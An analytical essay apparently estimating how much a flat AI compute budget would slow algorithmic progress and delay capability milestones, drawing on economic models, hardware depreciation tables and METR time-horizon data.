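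In the model with labour, full automation makes L proportional to A × K, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill show that progress then accelerates without limit if

labour's share × λ/β > 1

With their numbers, this product is 0.33 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31. If labour were the only research input, the product would be 0.95, close to the threshold. Whether AI could set off runaway progress therefore depends heavily on how strongly research relies on compute for experiments.

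Even far below the threshold, AI researchers would help a developer on a flat budget. If compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers both grow 1.4-fold a year, the steady state becomes

growth of A = 0.95 × 0.34 / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.47

or about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.24-fold for a fixed human staff. That is still well below threefold. But the switch to AI labour could also bring a sudden large increase in the number of researchers, and progress would run above the steady rate until the easier ideas had been used up.

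### Can labour replace experiments?

That calculation assumes that labour's share of the research effort stays at one-third however abundant labour becomes, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute of exactly 1. If σ is greater than 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is less than 1, progress has a maximum speed while compute is fixed, no matter how many researchers are added.

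Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a developer should respond by using much more compute per researcher, so Whitfill and Wu used the size of that response to estimate σ. Their estimate from 27 yearly observations was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

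Research on larger models may need larger experiments, so they then counted how many training runs of the size of the developer's largest models its research compute could support, rather than counting FLOP. Such runs became more expensive even as each FLOP got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional large experiments.

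We can't tell from the data which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every developer. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024.

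Progress over the past decade also counts against the second estimate. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size. If those experiments were an essential input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it doesn't seem to have. On a flat budget, research compute and the largest training runs could both grow 1.4-fold a year, so a developer could keep running the same number of full-size experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, a cap would slow algorithmic progress mainly by stopping recruitment.

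Davidson also calculates the maximum speed for various values of σ. He gives labour and compute equal weight, keeps compute fixed and makes labour unlimited:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed of algorithmic progress, relative to today |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | about 30× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply limits between 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI, for example, has cited a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing as a reason to expect runaway progress to fizzle out. Davidson finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and doubts that it is even as low as 30-fold. More thinking can't replace a factory's machines, but researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms also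 reduce the compute each experiment needs. Also, the economic estimates describe the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

Davidson gives good reasons not to copy σ from a washing-machine factory, but his preferred range for the underlying parameter, −0.2 to 0 (a σ between 0.83 and 1), is a judgement rather than a measurement. A developer under a cap needs much less than runaway progress, though. In the version with one-third labour, a flat budget reduces the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 1.1 to 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, about a fifth of its former rate. Even with a sixfold limit, AI labour could cancel that slowdown for a time. But the developer would need enormous amounts of AI labour to get near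 the limit, and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

### What developers have measured

AI systems already do much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

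More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures that track research output more closely. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. People tend to overestimate such gains, and an influential earlier experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on choices that come up in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

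To judge whether AI's contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as λ/β: about 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year;
- the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from better algorithms: about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency;
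- the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so the last quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has made research four times as productive since then, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

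This result depends on the assumed return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But 9% is probably too high, because it assumes that the staff's own estimate is accurate and that a gain in people's productivity is a gain in the whole research effort, which also includes experiments. With a twofold gain, the figure is only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold for either return.

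Even if feedback stays below the threshold for runaway progress, AI assistance could make a flat budget noticeably more productive. At 9% per point and a return of 1, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. A lasting 1% increase in research effort from other sources, such as cheaper experiments, would then eventually improve algorithms by 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3%. With the twofold productivity gain, the improvement would be 1.4%.

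*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a more recent and more optimistic analysis, treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. AI progress increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute. With a fixed number of chips and researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. If AI does more work per unit of compute but learns no new tasks, the work left to humans limits progress. If it learns new tasks but does no more work per unit of compute, developers have to spread the same chips over more work.

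Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07. The uncertainty is large, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Sustained acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure is probably too high as a forecast for developers under a cap. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but, as he acknowledges, leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which a flat budget would tighten. Nobody has shown, though, that those limits would be decisive. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, writing for METR (2026), don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule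 out a long and rapid acceleration.

### AI researchers also cost money

A developer pays for AI labour from the same budget as everything else. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that the daily cost of coding agents for the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That would pay for four hours of a human researcher's time at $150 an hour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, and it can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100%.

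While its budget is rising, a developer can pay for agents without giving anything up. On a flat budget, running agents takes chips away from experiments and model training, so the developer gains only if the agents' work is worth more than the work it displaces.

So far, that depends on the task. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, but the models made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents found some improvements cheaply, but that spending more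 than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further gains.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that can pick only the apples on the lower branches. Buying more robots empties those branches faster, but reaching the higher ones takes a taller robot, meaning a more capable model, and training one also uses compute. The speedrun may make agents look worse than they are in ordinary research, because so many people had already searched it for improvements. The human cost is also very uncertain, and newer models may find improvements that these agents can't.

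Unlike wages, the price of AI labour falls, which gives it one advantage over human labour on a flat budget. If chips keep improving at their usual rate, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, and more efficient models need less computing for the same work. A developer under a cap would therefore have good reason to move money from hiring to agents, until the agents produced more ideas than it could afford to test.

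## What growth rate is left when spending stops rising?

If each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months. On a flat budget, it grows only through the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar and whatever gain researchers can still get from algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. The gain from algorithms could range from almost nothing to the full threefold, depending on how much it relied on rising compute.

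### Five cases

The table shows five combinations. The results are simple arithmetic on inputs from different sources, none of which published the results as forecasts. The last column divides the logarithm of each growth factor by the logarithm of 15, so 50% would mean progress at half the former speed.

| What happens on a flat budget | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Share of the former logarithmic rate |
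| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms unaffected (1.49 × 3) | 4.5× | 5.6 months | 55% |
| Algorithms at their fixed-compute rate (1.49 × 1.9) | 2.8× | 8 months | 38% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute (1.49 × 1.31) | 2.0× | 12 months | 25% |
| Hardware gains alone (1.49 × 1) | 1.5× | 21 months | 15% |
| Weaker hardware gains, algorithms in proportion (1.2 × 1.13) | 1.4× | 27 months | 11% |

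The 4.5-fold case removes only the growth in spending. Dividing 15 by the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs gives nearly the same result, 4.3. Unless AI systems speed up research, the 4.5-fold rate is an upper limit, because part of the threefold gain came from larger training runs and from research budgets that a cap would freeze.

The 2.8-fold case uses Forethought's estimate that algorithms would have improved 1.9-fold a year if compute had stayed constant. But compute keeps growing on a flat budget, so 2.8 is slightly too low. If fivefold growth in compute accounts for the whole difference between 1.9-fold and threefold, then 1.49-fold growth brings back a factor of

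(3 / 1.9)^(log 1.49 / log 5) ≈ 1.12

Effective compute would then grow 3.2-fold a year, or 43% of the former rate. But the 1.9-fold estimate comes from years when developers were adding researchers and experiments, so it fits the first years of a cap better than the later ones.

The 2.0-fold case follows the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress eventually slows as much as the growth in compute for experiments. On a logarithmic scale, 1.49-fold growth is a quarter as fast as fivefold growth, so algorithms also improve a quarter as fast, or 3^0.25 ≈ 1.31-fold a year. The 25% share doesn't depend on how quickly algorithms improved before the cap. If they improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, effective compute was growing 50-fold a year and would grow 2.6-fold on a flat budget, still a quarter of the former rate. If the cap doesn't affect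 algorithmic progress, assuming tenfold rather than threefold improvement raises the share from 55% to 69%.

Hardware gains would be the only source of growth if algorithms stopped improving altogether, which seems unlikely because researchers could keep running experiments on their existing chips. The 1.5-fold rate is still useful, because training compute itself would grow at that rate in every case with normal hardware progress.

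The slowest case assumes that chip companies' research budgets have stalled too, so price-performance improves by only 20% a year and algorithmic progress also slows. This is pessimistic, because an extrapolation from Moore's law suggested that chips would still improve by about 25% a year after a decade of constant research effort.

How algorithmic progress responds to the cap matters more than any other input. With hardware gains at 1.49-fold a year, the share of the growth rate that remains is 15% if algorithms stop improving and 55% if they improve threefold a year. With algorithmic progress at 1.9-fold, raising hardware gains from 1.2-fold to 1.49-fold increases the share only from 30% to 38%. Replacing 1.49-fold with 1.4-fold, which longer records of chip prices support, therefore makes little difference. It lowers the first three cases to 4.2-fold, 2.7-fold and 1.8-fold.

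A single developer or industry could pass through more than one of these cases. Growth might start near threefold a year, while researchers were still working through ideas that suited their existing scale, then slow gradually towards twofold as research effort stopped growing. The long-run rate depends on how much of the research effort is labour. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and staff numbers stay the same, Whitfill and colleagues' model gives growth of about 1.7-fold a year when labour's share is one-third, as OpenAI's budget suggests, and about 1.6-fold when it is two-thirds, as they assumed. If labour's share were one-third and AI systems did the researchers' work, the rate would be about 2.2-fold.

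### From effective compute to capability

The shares in the table describe a slowdown in capability only if capability depends on effective compute in a regular way. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is a power function of effective compute:

time horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.454

Ten times as much effective compute then makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Under a power law, the growth rates of effective compute and the time horizon are proportional, so if effective compute growth falls to 38% of its earlier rate, time horizon growth does too.

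The team tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. For most of the 30 data points, the team inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores. After the team gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single exponent explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after adjusting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size.

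The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and the time horizon levels off somewhat among the largest models. If that flattening is real, each further gain in capability takes a larger increase in effective compute, and a cap would slow capability growth more than the shares suggest.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year. If the score rises in line with the logarithm of effective compute, it would rise by about 5 points a year when effective compute grows at 38% of its former rate. That is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning training.

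### Purchases and installed chips

The table treats compute as bought afresh each year. But chips last several years, so if a company has been buying more of them each year, its installed computing power will grow faster than 1.49-fold for a while after spending levels off.

Suppose that a company owns its chips, that its yearly purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year (the current rate for the whole chip market) and that it retires chips after five years. If last year's purchases count as 1, those of the four years before were 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and 0.026, so the company has 1.65 installed. In the first year of flat spending, it buys 1.49 and retires 0.026:

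1.65 + 1.49 − 0.026 ≈ 3.11

The installed total has grown by a factor of 3.11 / 1.65 ≈ 1.89. In later years, the company retires larger batches of chips, and growth slows to 1.49-fold in the fifth year. The table also covers a case where chips stop improving and a case where a company rents its chips on a flat bill.

| Year of the cap | Flat purchases | Flat purchases, chips stop improving | Flat rental bill |
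| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.89× | 1.59× | 1.10× |
| 2 | 1.69× | 1.36× | 1.22× |
| 3 | 1.60× | 1.24× | 1.46× |
| 4 | 1.54× | 1.14× | 1.78× |
| 5 | 1.49× | 1.00× | 2.10× |
| All five years | 11.7× | 3.0× | 7.3× |

An owner's computing power would grow 11.7-fold in five years, compared with 7.3-fold at a steady 1.49-fold a year. It would triple in that time even if chips stopped improving. The effect might be slightly larger for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If spending had been capped at the end of that year, the stock would have about doubled in 2026.

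Chips may not last five years. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), an article for investors, suggests that the economic life of leading AI hardware may be closer to three years. A company would then have to replace about a third of its chips each year to maintain capacity. With a three-year life, the growth factor in the example would be 1.85 in the first year, 1.63 in the second and 1.49 in the third. Computing power would still grow tenfold over five years, because the chips the company retires early are much weaker than their replacements.

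Owners under a cap would have more reason to keep old chips. Nvidia's total installed computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and at that pace Epoch AI finds that older generations fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction. In the example with a five-year life, the newest year's purchases make up 61% of installed computing power before the cap but only 38% after five years of flat spending, so age alone would be a weaker reason to replace a chip. A data centre short of electricity might still replace its chips early, since newer ones do more computing with the same electricity.

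The first years of a flat budget look much worse for a company that rents its chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. Suppose a renter's contracts all last five years at a fixed price, and it has added chips on the same schedule as the owner. Once its bill stops rising, it can rent new chips only when old contracts expire. Few expire at first, because it signed most of them recently. Its computing power grows by only 10% in the first year, but more than doubles in the fifth, when the largest contracts run out.

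Actual contracts vary in length, and some commit a developer to chips that suppliers haven't delivered yet. If Anthropic stopped signing new deals, its bill would still rise as the chips it had already ordered arrived. Rental prices also don't always fall. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year as developers competed for scarce capacity, so a new contract bought less computing per dollar despite better chips. A cap across the industry would probably ease that shortage.

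### A larger share for the final run

A developer can also make its largest training run grow faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs, which produce the released models, with the R&D compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public. They calculated each final run's cost from its FLOP, assuming a range of rental prices and utilisation rates. By their estimate, final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

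They compared these figures with an estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others. Epoch AI counted the final runs of models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 for that estimate, but not the experimental runs that prepared for them.

If OpenAI raised the share of its research compute used for final training runs from 9.6% to MiniMax's 22.6%, it could make those runs about 2.4 times as large while cutting its other research compute by only 14%. A share of 50% would make them 5.2 times as large but cut other research compute by 45%. A flat budget buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so keeping training compute growing fivefold a year would require an extra factor of 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 annually. The 2.4-fold increase could sustain that growth for about nine months, and the 5.2-fold increase for about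 16 months.

Shifting more compute to final training runs would slow later algorithmic progress, because most of the other research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and other work that improves the next model. Developers could already make this shift, but they keep the final runs' share low, which suggests that they value the other work more. A cap would not obviously change that judgement.

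Both the MiniMax figure and the size of the reserve are uncertain. Excluding the Hailuo video models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, which leaves less to gain from reallocation.

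### Longer training runs

Developers can also train for longer. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects this growth to end when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to start the run later, with better chips and algorithms.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived the limit from a simple trade-off. Suppose that a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date, has a fixed budget and can't change its chips during the run. If it trains for L years, and price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the compute it gets is proportional to

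L × e^(−g × L)

Training for longer increases L, but it also means starting earlier with worse chips, which reduces the exponential term. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If a developer also has to settle on its algorithms at the start, g becomes the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. With price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, Epoch AI gets

L = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

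The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training runs reach the limit around May 2027, but the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

A cap would raise the limit on the length of training runs if it slowed progress, because developers would gain less by waiting to start. With effective compute growing 4.5-fold a year on a flat budget, the best length is about 8 months. It rises to 11.5 months at 2.8-fold and to about 18 months at 2.0-fold. Sevilla and colleagues also found that growing budgets can shorten the best run, since a developer that waits has more money to spend. With the growth rates they used in 2022, removing that incentive lengthened the best run from 6.5 months to about 14 months. The effect is smaller if developers can add new chips during a run, as Epoch AI now thinks they can.

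Epoch AI's trend puts training time at roughly 7 months in late 2026. Extending a run to 11.5 months would multiply its compute by 1.6, and extending it to 18 months would multiply it by 2.5. But a longer run on the same chips takes chip-hours away from other work, so this reserve overlaps with giving the final run a larger share of compute. A developer that has already moved half of its research compute to final runs has much less room to lengthen them, unless it trains fewer models. The model also doesn't apply well to short-term rental, where the best strategy is to wait and then train briefly on very many chips.

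The limit is open to dispute. A LessWrong post, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, tests the theory against actual training runs. In a reply, a defender of the theory concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. A cap would slow that improvement, though a developer would still lose customers by releasing later than its competitors.

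### A larger share of the world's chips

If spending levelled off across the industry, the leading developers could still grow by taking chips from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together with xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller language-model companies and to other uses such as recommendation systems and image generation.

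Some of this compute is already moving from one company to another. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site.

Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. Under an industry-wide spending cap, the world total would grow more slowly, by factors of 1.89 and 1.69 in the first two years if chips last five years. If the two developers still quadrupled their compute each year, they would have 42% of the total after one year and would need every AI chip in the world after two.

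They would also need much more money, so a developer with a flat budget can't use this reserve unless its competitors' demand falls and makes chips cheaper. Under an industry-wide cap, investors would have to move funds from other AI businesses to the leaders. That could happen if customers kept switching to the best models, and frontier capability could then stay close to its old trend for a year or so while the industry's total spending stayed flat.

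### Another 2,000-fold increase

Over decades, these reserves matter less than the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares how fast training systems are growing this decade with how fast they would grow if funding stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov expected its site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time gives 5.0, which matches the dashboard's rate for training compute.

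He put the cost of the Abilene system at $22–28 billion. Continuing the trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and a $770 billion one in 2030, which he thought developers couldn't fund without a transformative commercial success. From 2022 to 2028, compute would have grown about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take

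log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

so it would arrive around 2050.

One commenter reached a faster rate by looking at chip supply instead of budgets. He multiplied expected growth in chip production, 1.3-fold a year, by growth in computing speed per unit of chip area, 1.2-fold a year, to get about 1.55-fold. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. The two estimates are closer than they look, because his doesn't hold spending flat. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, growth of 1.55-fold implies that spending still rises by about 11% a year, which is plausible for an industry whose boom has ended.

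The commenter also suggested that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. Nesov replied that margins account for at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would shorten the 22.5 years by only 2.8. Slower hardware progress would matter more, because at 1.2-fold a year the second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years.

Nesov's calculation covers only training compute. If algorithms also improved threefold a year between 2022 and 2028, effective compute would grow by much more than 2,000-fold. If algorithms then improved 1.9-fold a year and compute grew 1.4-fold a year, developers would need 14 to 15 years to repeat that increase.

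Nesov says the second increase in compute might help less than the first because developers are running out of text. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time, and they need more text than ordinary models to make the best use of their training compute. Nesov estimates that the ideal amount for a very sparse model trained on the 2028 system would be 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before filtering. Repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but further repetition helps less and less. He therefore expects developers to put much of the 2028 system's compute to other uses, such as training on video.

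Developers would face this shortage with or without a cap, but they would reach it sooner if their budgets kept rising. Slower growth in compute would give them more time to find substitutes. But because of the shortage, a forecast based on compute alone could be too optimistic about the years after 2028, whether the extra compute comes from larger budgets or cheaper chips.

### What a halt would require

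Since computing gets cheaper every year, spending would have to fall to stop the growth in compute. If price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, yearly purchases of computing power stay constant when spending changes by a factor of

1 / 1.49 ≈ 0.67

or falls by about 33% a year. Algorithms would still make each unit of compute more productive. If they kept improving threefold a year, spending would have to fall by 1 − 1 / (1.49 × 3) ≈ 78% a year to hold purchases of effective compute constant. If they improved 1.9-fold, the necessary fall would be 65%.

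In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a smaller fall could be enough in the long run. If spending fell by 33% a year, compute for experiments would stop growing, and growth in effective compute would approach zero without reaching it. AI systems that did research could prolong that growth.

A company's installed computing power can also keep growing when its purchases stay constant. The owner in the earlier example would triple its installed total over the next four years, because it would replace small batches of old chips with large batches of new ones. To prevent any growth in the first year, it would have to buy no more computing power than it retired, which is less than 2% of its installed total. That would require cutting spending by about 98%.

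Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. That annual spending would be about $220 billion in 2029 if it fell by 33% a year, and about $8 billion if it fell by 78% a year.

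## How much later would capabilities arrive?

A cap delays distant capabilities more than near ones. If progress fell to a quarter of its old pace, a capability that was three months away would arrive in a year, but one that was ten years away would take forty. Estimating these delays requires a measure of capability and a rule for how that measure changes with effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues use METR's time horizon, which at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

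### From compute to time horizon

The team starts from an equation for growth rates, measured as yearly changes in the natural logarithm:

horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the team's research model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as compute for experiments. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of research compute, then

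horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. The team infers that γ was also constant, which means the time horizon is a power function of effective compute. That inference depends on the research model being right, so the team checked it against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models.

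For the Llama models, the team also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The levelling-off among the largest models may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter. Leading developers have probably kept this ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, the team replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The correction improved the fit, but some of the levelling-off remained.

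The team's estimates pass a rough check. With γ at 0.454, λ/β at 0.95 and OpenAI's research compute growing 3.7-fold a year, as the team's sources estimate, the horizon should double every 7.2 months, which is almost exactly what METR observed. The agreement is encouraging because γ comes from open models that OpenAI didn't train, but all three inputs are so uncertain that some of the agreement must be luck.

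The same equation gives an estimate of algorithmic progress:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = horizon growth / γ − growth of training compute

A seven-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.6, so effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year, close to the 15-fold that separate estimates for training compute and algorithms imply. After subtracting the growth in training compute among the models METR tested, the team gets about 3.5-fold a year for algorithms, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, which is too wide to settle how fast algorithms improve. Unlike estimates based on loss, this estimate includes gains from post-training.

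### Delays under OpenAI's projected spending

If γ and λ/β stay constant, future growth in the horizon follows from future growth in compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

The team applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. It assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly, although spending doesn't level off.

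Even this slowdown would cause long delays. Models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would arrive seven years behind the trend. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by only about two years.

The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone because more of the work remains when the slowdown begins. If a milestone would have taken T more years at the old pace, and growth falls to a share s of its former rate, then

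delay = T × (1/s − 1)

If progress slows to half its old pace, a milestone that was two years away arrives two years late, and one that was six years away arrives six years late. Models reach a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length well before they reach 80%, so the 80% milestone is further away and is delayed longer.

A mistake about the pace of progress shifts a forecast more than a mistake about today's level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. One-month tasks were about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, that milestone would come 218 days later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would come 4.8 years later.

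METR expected a compute slowdown to have a milder effect than Whitfill and colleagues later did. It thought limits on compute would slow horizon growth "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, developers can't buy algorithmic progress without buying compute, because research runs on the same chips. METR also thought that AI systems would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for one-month tasks. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their delays apply only as long as compute, and not labour, limits research.

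### What if returns diminish?

The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models may mean that γ falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that allows γ to fall. It explained 97% of the variation instead of 95%, and the fitted γ did fall. With this curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

Diminishing returns delay a milestone more when compute growth has slowed, because they increase the compute the milestone requires and a developer has to accumulate the extra compute at the slower rate. When γ is 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. If γ fell to 0.3 (a made-up value), it would take 10 times as much. That drop in γ adds about three and a half months to each doubling if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 14 months if it grows at a quarter of that pace, or about 2-fold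 a year.

The evidence for diminishing returns is weak. A curve with an extra parameter will nearly always fit better, and this one was fitted to only two model families. If γ had been falling quickly among leading models, the time horizon should have grown more slowly in recent years unless something else compensated, but it has grown faster. There is even an argument for rising returns, because, as METR points out, an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower limit on the delay if returns diminish and an upper limit if they increase.

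### A truly flat budget

At Epoch AI's growth rates, compute on a flat budget grows about a quarter as fast as before, and under the rule the time horizon slows by the same factor. A seven-month doubling time would become about 28 months. In METR's more recent data, the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, and that doubling time would become about 16 months.

The table converts this into delays, assuming for illustration that the horizon at 50% reliability is 20 hours when the cap begins. The lengths are in working time.

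| Task length | Doublings needed | Delay if the horizon had been doubling every 4 months | Delay if it had been doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week (40 hours) | 1 | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| One month (167 hours) | 3.1 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

The 25% share could be slightly too low, because the rule concerns all research compute, which has grown more slowly at OpenAI than training compute has among leading models. If research compute grows 3.7-fold a year rather than fivefold, the share rises to 30% and the doubling times become 23 and 13 months. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, as longer records suggest, the share falls to 21% and the doubling times become 33 and 19 months.

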